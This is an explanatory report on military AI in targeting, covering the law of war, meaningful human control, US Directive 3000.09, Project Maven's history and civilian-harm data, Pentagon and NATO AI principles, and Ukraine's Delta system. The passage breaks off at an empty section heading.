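# AI in Wartime Defence and the Effort to Keep It Under Human Control

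## Military AI, the law of war and the meaning of human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images for enemy equipment, combine intelligence from many sensors, suggest targets and guide weapons to them. They also use it for supply, repairs and paperwork, where mistakes usually do less harm. Debate about the use of force centres on two kinds of system. A *decision-support system* is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions, which a person accepts or rejects. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

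Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but decision-support AI is probably more common in present wars. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the neutral organisation that states have tasked with protecting people in armed conflict. A March 2026 post on its law and policy blog described decision-support AI as fully integrated into current conflicts, mostly in planning before anyone fires.

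Many governments that field military AI promise that it will be reliable, that they will use it lawfully and that people will keep control of force. What those promises mean in practice depends on how an attack comes about.

### The targeting cycle and where AI enters it

Militaries describe an attack as a series of steps called the *targeting cycle* or *kill chain*. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* explains that US joint forces use six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), while the US Army prefers its own cycle. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* also uses the six-step version. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, add an earlier phase in which commanders set their goals, and note that in practice the phases overlap and militaries return to earlier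 ones.

The first step is to find something that may be a target. Drones, satellites and radio receivers usually collect far more material than analysts can look at. Image-recognition software, trained on labelled pictures of objects such as tanks and guns, marks likely objects in the video. The Ukrainian ministry says that one such program analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time.

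Next, someone has to identify the object, fix its position and follow it if it moves. *Data fusion* software helps by combining information from different sources. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, sound detectors, ships' position signals and social media. The firm Primer markets a program that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, then translates and summarises it. Fusion can expose a mistake, for example when radar data conflict with a photograph, but it can also pass one on. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 warns that where several systems feed one decision, an error in the first can spread through the rest.

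The next step is to decide whether to attack and with what weapon. Target-recommendation software ranks possible targets for the staff who make that decision. It may rank people by how closely their calls, contacts and movements match those of people already under suspicion. Other tools match the target to an available weapon or estimate the damage an attack would cause around it. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also used mostly at this planning stage, to draft briefings, summarise reports and answer questions about options. Blanchard and Bruun cite a US start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public sign of the US military running any leading commercial model inside an autonomous weapon.

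During a strike, AI may steer a drone over the last stretch to its target, when the radio link may fail. This onboard software is called *terminal guidance*, and an operator has usually already picked the target. An autonomous weapon picks the target itself. It need not contain AI in the modern sense, and some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons. After the strike, staff assess the damage, sometimes with software that helps judge it from images, and decide whether to strike again.

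The Ukrainian ministry says that when the work was done by hand, it could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer from when an observer first saw a target to when troops opened fire. The ministry sees AI's main contribution as shortening each step rather than replacing any.

Armies have had decision-support software since the 1970s, when programmers wrote out its rules as decision trees. Current systems learn their rules from data, which makes them more capable and harder to inspect. Wood and colleagues object to treating all these systems simply as "AI", because they fail in different ways and a decisive criticism of one may not apply to another. A face-recognition program may do worse on some ethnic groups, while an audio program may flag a harmless local idiom as a threat.

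### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

US policy classifies weapons by the person's role in the final steps of the cycle. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for Congress, sets out the terms. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon attacks only the target or group of targets that a person has selected. The standard example is a fire-and-forget missile, which flies without further help to the tank the pilot has chosen. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a *human out of the loop*, no further human action is necessary after launch. Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar signals and dives on their source, works this way. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

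The American Patriot air-defence system shows how small the difference between these categories may be. In manual mode an operator must order each engagement, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it, so the human is on the loop. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F-18. According to teaching slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the batteries were believed to be in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the system, attributes the incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

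Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's settings, rules of engagement and chain of command determine what kind of system it is at least as much as its hardware does. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person can prevent the harm, but if they approve whatever appears on the screen, the software is in practice an autonomous weapon.

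This has led to demands for *meaningful human control*, which requires a person to understand and be able to direct the use of force, not just approve it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. They break it into understanding, the power to intervene and traceable responsibility. They also describe a 2018 proposal by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions: the mechanism behind an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and someone must own that mechanism. A weapon that continues its attack after a school bus pulls up beside the target fails the first condition, even if officers approved the attack.

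There is no generally agreed definition of "meaningful human control", and the United States criticises the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that states in Geneva in March 2026 were still sharply divided over a rival wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

### What the law of war demands

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, has no special rule for AI. It binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. Much of it is set out in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 parties as of June 2025; the United States and Iran signed but never ratified, and Israel did not sign. Customary law, the body of practice that states accept as binding,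 still applies to all three. It includes the duty to take precautions, as Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* notes.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building can therefore gain or lose protection within days. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or a school has no military use. This rule is hard to apply to software that produces a probability, because the treaty does not specify a percentage at which doubt ends. A force that targets everyone above a certain score is deciding for itself how much doubt the law allows.

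*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so severe civilian harm does not by itself prove a violation. Some armed forces already estimate civilian casualties by computer, but this covers only one side of the comparison, and no formula converts deaths into military advantage. Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, traces the habit of quantifying targets to the Vietnam War and argues that heavy reliance on models can displace the judgement the rule requires.

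*Precautions* are the practical duties of those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is especially hard to meet with an autonomous weapon, because someone has to notice the change after launch and still be able to stop the attack.

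The extent of the duty depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that the word refers to the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to the text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. On that reading, good software can make the duty stricter, because a force with a tool that detects civilians near a target can feasibly do more to spare them.

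Even before any fighting, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon or method of warfare must also carry out a *legal weapons review* to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty prescribes no procedure and does not oblige the state to publish the result. Software is harder to review than a shell because an update can change what the software does. The ICRC wants states to also review decision-support systems that influence how forces use weapons, and to repeat the review whenever a system's function or use changes.

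A human being has to answer for an unlawful attack. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls this undisputed, but adds that policy debates have neglected how it would work in practice. Under the Protocol, a person commits a war crime by wilfully attacking civilians, or by wilfully launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian loss. Commanders are liable if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or should have known from the information they had, and failed to take the feasible steps against it.

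Both rules depend on what a person knew. An officer who accepts a false recommendation in good faith would be hard to convict, and so would the engineer who chose the training data years before. A system's behaviour reflects the decisions of many people, which Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands problem". The state remains responsible for its forces, which may matter more to victims seeking redress than to people who want an individual held to account.

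### Control that someone can check

It is difficult to test whether a military AI system is "trustworthy" or "controlled." Five narrower properties are easier to test, because an inspector could ask for evidence of each. Most appear in some form in the ICRC's recommendations.

| Property | Evidence to ask for | What tends to undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known error rates in the conditions of use | Counts of missed targets and of false alarms, with civilians and enemy deception in the test | New terrain, new enemy tactics, software updates |
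| A person with time and information to refuse | Time spent on each recommendation, other intelligence consulted, recommendations refused | Haste, stress, automation bias |
| Records that allow reconstruction | Logs of the input data, software version, output and approval | Opaque models, many contributors |
| A way to stop the system | Trials of the halt command; a procedure for withdrawing faulty software | Jamming, attacks faster than human reaction |
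| A responsible commander | A named officer who can halt the system and knows its limits | Authority spread over staffs and suppliers |

A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a target-recognition system. Ukraine's 70 per cent measures how much enemy equipment the software finds, not how often it marks a tractor as a tank. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the mix of objects in view. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, while friendly aircraft dominated the 41,000 sorties overhead. As an illustration, if each sortie had passed one battery and the system had mistaken only one aircraft in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms. Even if it had also caught all nine real attacks,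 about four in five alarms would have been false.

A large training set does not prove that a system is reliable. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm that learned from more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would run for little more than nine hours as cinema film, and ask whether that is enough. The comparison is slightly unfair, since well-chosen stills are more varied than film, but they are right to question the number. Training data also becomes outdated during a war. The ICRC points out that each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other, so a model may need retraining.

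The reviewer's power to refuse is the easiest property to fake. The ICRC warns that *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, grows under pressure and can make the human a "rubber stamp". It asks that users check outputs against all other intelligence reasonably available, and that interfaces let them challenge a result. A low refusal rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive. A force could find out which by inserting known false targets among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers approve.

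Operators need a link to a weapon to stop it after launch, and jamming may cut that link. They therefore have to exercise some control before launch by limiting the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The ICRC recommends all of these limits, along with a self-destruct mechanism where supervision is not feasible. It also wants users to review each case afterwards and to suspend software that has shown a fault until it is fixed and retested, both of which require records.

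### Speed against control

The case for speed is strong. A gun that has fired will soon move. According to the MIT slides, the Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews expected in 2003 had flight times of between three and seven minutes, which is why the system had an automatic mode. No staff can watch 100,000 video streams. A state under invasion may reasonably field a half-tested tool when the alternative is to lose soldiers today. Because the enemy adapts, a year of testing may certify the tool for conditions that no longer exist. Delay can also lead to civilian deaths if the launcher under scrutiny is aiming at a city.

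Speed also creates dangers. Blanchard and Bruun note that it allows more attacks in quick succession, before better information about a target arrives. The ICRC warns of miscalculation and escalation, and recommends "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. It does not oppose the software itself, and accepts that careful use may reduce civilian harm by giving commanders a quicker, fuller picture of the situation.

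Commanders have practical reasons to want control over their weapons. A weapon that misfires can waste ammunition, kill friendly troops and lose the trust of its crew. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts how a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile; both aviators ejected safely. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets requirements that serve practical as well as legal purposes. It requires tests in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, such a weapon must also finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask for human input.

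Armies do not have an equal interest in all five properties of control, though. Reliability and a working halt command protect the force that owns the weapon. Time to refuse a doubtful target, and records that an outsider could use, mainly protect people on the other side, so an army in a hurry has less reason to provide them. It learns of a lost pilot within hours, but reports of civilians killed in enemy territory may arrive late, be disputed, or never reach it at all.

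## 2012 to 2023: the first rules and the first use of AI in targeting

The Pentagon issued rules for autonomous weapons in 2012, five years before it first used AI to look for targets in a war zone. Those rules mostly did not cover the new software, which only flagged objects for people. Broader principles for military AI began to appear in 2020, when the software had already been in the field for two years.

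### Directive 3000.09

On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, replaced it on 25 January 2023 with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The revised text still does not forbid autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) notes.

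Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement applies to the design, a weapon can meet it without anyone approving a particular target. The main public source on the early years of AI in US targeting is *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that military leaders keep promising a human in the loop, while the written policy implies something more like supervision.

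The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not fixing this, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. US officials defend the word as flexible. A ship facing a salvo of missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a weapon that searches a town, and no single rule would suit both. The argument is fair, but it means the standard depends on whoever applies it.

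Three senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces field them. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must verify that the design allows for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then require tests under realistic conditions, training for operators, a full legal review, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon goes through the whole process again.

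The 2023 version exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, the directive's name for those with a human in the loop;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way (an addition of 2023);
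- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 would normally fit the exemption for defending bases, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside it.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 text excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The revision also drops a 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft be designed not to start choosing their own targets if the radio link was lost. The practical effect may be small, because the new text treats a drone built to switch over in this way as having an autonomous mode, which requires review. Still, the old rule directly addressed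 loss of contact, which is most likely to result from jamming.

The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

For AI in targeting, though, the directive's definitions matter more than any of these gaps. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and they may use software for "cuing potential targets to operators", ranking targets or timing the shot, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets to attack. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. A program that finds targets in drone video is therefore exempt from the senior review whether lawyers classify it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon or as an intelligence tool. If it is only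 an intelligence tool, the directive's testing rules do not apply either.

### Project Maven and the shortage of analysts

By 2016 the US military was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson gives the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed much of what it showed. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, proposed having image-recognition software search the video first.

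Cukor had been frustrated with military software since 2001, when his unit in Afghanistan kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables. A decade later he helped bring in a data platform from Palantir. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the platform showed US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. For what became Project Maven, a colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This persuaded Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

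Maven was publicly described as a way to sort video. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects. Work told Manson that he saw AI as a route to autonomy, including a system that would identify targets and match them with weapons. If Manson is right, the public description left out the use that matters most under the law of war.

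Outsiders have had little chance to examine the project because its budget is classified and the Pentagon has for years exempted it from freedom-of-information requests. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, many of them with people who built or used the system. Kraus suggests that readers may wonder whether these sources sometimes gave Manson a selective view, but Manson's account includes many failures that do not flatter them.

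Cukor wanted Google to do the work. Its research lab DeepMind didn't respond and he made no headway with its Google Brain team, but Google Cloud was looking for customers and accepted. The contract was for image-recognition algorithms and a map display that Manson describes as "a kind of Google Earth for war". In 2018 Google employees discovered the contract and protested against taking part in the business of war. The company decided not to renew it and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and surveillance, a promise it dropped in 2025.

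The protest had more effect on which company did the work than on the work itself. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them while another firm maintained them, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and ended the arrangement. Microsoft and Amazon also worked on the project.

Cukor meanwhile turned to Palantir, which he had known since 2009, for the display. The company was in a weak position at the Pentagon, having sued the Army in 2016 to get its products considered. Palantir initially did not want to make what it saw as a mere user interface. Over about six months it built a prototype in competition with other companies, and the prototype became the Maven Smart System, which US forces later used in the war with Iran. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He denies it, and Manson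 understands that no complaint was upheld.

Some members of the Maven team think the Google protest led to deaths. After a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one team member wrote that the ten would have lived if nobody had delayed putting AI on drone feeds. But the drone crew had already found the targeted car and followed it for hours. They misjudged what its driver was doing, and software that detects cars would not obviously have corrected them. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how".

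### First use in Somalia, Iraq and Syria

Work had asked for AI in the field by the end of 2017. That December, the team installed its first algorithms at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The software reached Iraq and Syria the same month, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars that also relies on Manson's reporting for the date.

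The team chose Somalia partly because one member knew a commander there, and partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Testing there lowered the risk to the Pentagon's reputation and operations, but Somalis near a strike were in as much danger as people anywhere else.

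The software worked badly. It examined each frame of video separately and could find an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so its markings flickered on and off. It also marked almost everything. The analysts soon disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' job to work beside them. They experimented with the display, including whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinion began to shift during a live raid, when an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom no human had noticed.

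Even then, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of the investigation, reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. It takes these figures from Manson's book. They may not describe Somalia, since engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali footage. It is also unclear whether "accuracy" here refers to missed objects or false alarms.

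Cukor fielded the software in this state on purpose. He argued that AI would become reliable, and soldiers would learn to use it, only if they had it in real wars before it was ready. The argument has some merit, because a test range in the United States could hardly have shown that flickering boxes would drive analysts to unplug the system. But his approach reversed the order in Directive 3000.09, which puts testing before fielding. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor would not let his team break the law but minded less if they broke policy. By 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan.

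### The Barisha strike

The best-documented case of civilian harm in Maven's first years is from Syria. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat home from their work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

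Barakat told his story to the American broadcaster NPR soon afterwards, but Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026. The US military rejected his claim of harm. According to The Intercept's version of Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the military opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success. The commander made the fatal judgement that the vehicle was hostile, in the middle of a raid. Without the detection, he might never have had to decide. More detections mean more decisions of this kind, but no more time for each. The public does not know how long the commander had at Barisha or what else he knew about the vehicle.

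The US military first publicly connected Maven with particular strikes in February 2024, when Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said it had helped to identify targets in strikes that hit Iraq. Airwars reports that up to three civilians died in those strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

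### Did civilian harm in Somalia rise because of Maven?

Individual cases cannot show whether AI made strikes more or less dangerous to civilians overall. On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to find out using data from Somalia, where Airwars has records of alleged US strikes since 2007. Shabibi compared the number of strikes attributed to US forces, and the civilian harm reported from them, in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures.

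| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths rose more than threefold, while the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the rest.

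The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. The published rates imply roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before and 32 out of 153 after. If strikes were independent of each other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The study's death counts also seem high compared with Airwars' own. Its two minimums add up to 104 over four years, while an archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of only 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The Airwars page counts only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair, so the study probably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its assessments.

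A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also increased its use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI.

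The timing supports this explanation. The designation came about eight months before Maven, so the "before" period covers both strict and looser rules, while the "after" period covers only the looser ones. Strikes were already increasing. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's total. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The analysts at Baledogle also disconnected the software for a time, so it probably played no part in some of the strikes in the "after" period.

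Strikes in this period could go badly wrong without any known use of AI. In April 2018, a US missile killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam near El Buur, Somalia. According to *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023), the military's own review found that analysts felt pressure to strike quickly and disagreed about who was in the targeted vehicle and how many people it held. The Pentagon nevertheless concluded that its personnel had followed procedure (Turse, 2023).

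None of this rules out that Maven contributed to the deaths. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and most of the additional deaths came from additional strikes. Looser rules and faster software may well have worked together, since a force allowed to strike more often still has to find enough targets. A better comparison would begin in April 2017, so that the looser rules applied throughout, or would compare Somalia with Yemen. The best would separate the strikes that used Maven from those that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to establish the role of AI in a large enough sample. He claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, and it is a fair answer to people who advertise AI as a protection for civilians, but it does not show that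 the software caused any deaths in Somalia.

The article contains no response from the Pentagon, but the military has disputed or reassessed earlier counts of civilian harm in Somalia. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", without offering figures. In 2018 US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and considered two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). In 2020 a spokesperson told The Intercept (2020) that the command was working with Airwars and reassessing several allegations. By the end of 2025 US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths there since 2007, compared with Airwars' estimate of 91 to 167.

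### Principles for military AI, 2020 to 2023

As Maven spread, the Pentagon began writing rules for AI in general, not just weapons. On 21 February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five principles, which the 2023 directive reproduces. Military AI is to be *responsible* (people use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible), *equitable* (developers take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias), *traceable* (relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its data and design), *reliable* (it has well-defined uses and is tested within them) and *governable* (people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways).

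NATO adopted six principles in October 2021. Five closely resemble the Pentagon's: responsibility and accountability, bias mitigation, explainability and traceability, reliability, and governability. The sixth is lawfulness, which the Pentagon had left to its other rules. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and in November it issued a revised version that other states endorsed. The declaration, which is not legally binding, repeats most of these commitments and adds legal reviews, oversight by senior officials for high-consequence uses, and training to reduce automation bias.

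Some of these promises are specific enough for an inspector to test, and others depend on words that nobody has defined.

| Commitment | What an inspector could test | What remains undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined uses, with testing | Whether a written use exists and whether tests covered it, including after updates | How many errors are acceptable |
| Ability to switch off | Whether the halt command works in a trial | Which behaviour counts as "unintended" |
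| Traceability | Whether an auditor can follow the data, design and documentation | What an "appropriate" understanding is |
| Less bias | Which steps developers took; error rates for different groups | How much bias may remain |
| Judgment and care | Training records, and little else | What is "appropriate" in a given attack |
| Lawfulness | Whether lawyers completed a review | Whether their reasoning was sound, if the review stays secret |

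Traceability is the principle most relevant to Somalia. A force that followed it could say which strikes relied on Maven and what the software had shown. But the Pentagon promises this transparency to "relevant personnel", and the declaration likewise refers to defence personnel. A government can therefore keep the promise in full while researchers such as Shabibi still cannot tell which strikes were AI-assisted.

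Reliability is the easiest of the principles to quantify, but none of the three documents sets a numerical standard for it. A model that finds fewer than a tenth of the objects in front of it could satisfy the wording if someone had defined its use and tested it. The Pentagon evidently knew that more was necessary. The 2023 directive came three years after the principles and five years after Maven entered the field. It requires the Pentagon's research and AI chiefs to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the five principles, and puts the research chief in charge of work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions in weapons.

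## 2022 to 2024: Ukraine builds wartime AI and chooses how to regulate it

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had almost no military AI and no rules for it. It did have good battlefield software, built mostly by volunteers. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces this history. After Russia first seized Ukrainian territory in 2014, people from the technology industry built 11 systems for following and managing the fighting. None used machine learning, but they digitized the army's information, which developers later used to train AI.

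### Delta

Delta is the best known of these systems. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group, was flying reconnaissance drones in eastern Ukraine, but its sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns could fire. The group built Delta, a shared digital map, to solve this problem. Its co-founder Yaroslav Honchar told the New York Times reporters Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, that NATO paid for the work and that the Ukrainian army resisted it for years, preferring paper maps and radios. The army was developing an official rival, Dzvin, but bureaucracy and corruption held it back, and officers told CSIS that it no longer matters.

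In the first weeks of the invasion, Honchar used Delta in Kyiv to find weak points in the Russian columns. The Japan Times (2022) reported that headquarters deployed it for the fighting in the south that summer, although it had hardly been tested in battle. The defence ministry took Delta over from the volunteers in 2023, and the whole defence sector had officially adopted it by August 2024.

CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how the system works. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's long-delayed plan to link all its sensors and forces.) Drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors and scouts supply the information, and staff in eight centres along the front combine it. According to CEPA, another Washington think tank, drone crews also use live video to mark Russian positions, including possible hiding places. Each enemy object on the map has a classification,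 an image and a source, so a user who doubts a sighting can contact the person who reported it. Military personnel enter more than 600,000 objects a month.

Delta never deletes data. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed when it was first spotted, how often Ukrainian units had attacked it, and which units. These records are meant to stop units from wasting ammunition on wrecks. If Ukraine gave investigators access, the records would also provide much of the information needed to reconstruct a strike.

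Other programs run on top of the map. Drone crews use one that looks like a spreadsheet to book about 106,000 missions a month, so that Ukrainian units do not jam each other or compete for the same frequency. Another identifies friendly drones.

The defence ministry's innovation centre only began adding image recognition in 2024. That September, the ministry said that its program Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. That is some 50,000 a month, less than a tenth of what people were entering by hand, and the software may have counted the same piece more than once. CSIS says that Avengers can tell decoys from real equipment but gives no error rate. It concluded in late 2024 that AI at the front was still largely experimental and played a supporting role.

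By the summer of 2026 the software was doing more of the searching. Real Clear Defense (2026) dates the change to an upgrade in August 2025. In an underground command post, Méheut and Konovalova watched live video in which coloured frames marked what the software had found: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the coordinates, which put a marker on every nearby unit's map, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent its video to drone teams from two other units.

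Delta is a decision-support system because people decided how to respond to the red frame. The orange frame is sensible design because it shows the operator that the software's result is uncertain. The reporters do not mention a colour for civilians.

A battalion chief of staff said that the time from reporting an enemy position to firing the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Much of that gain probably comes from the shared map rather than from AI, since radio calls had caused the earlier delay.

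### Reports from civilians

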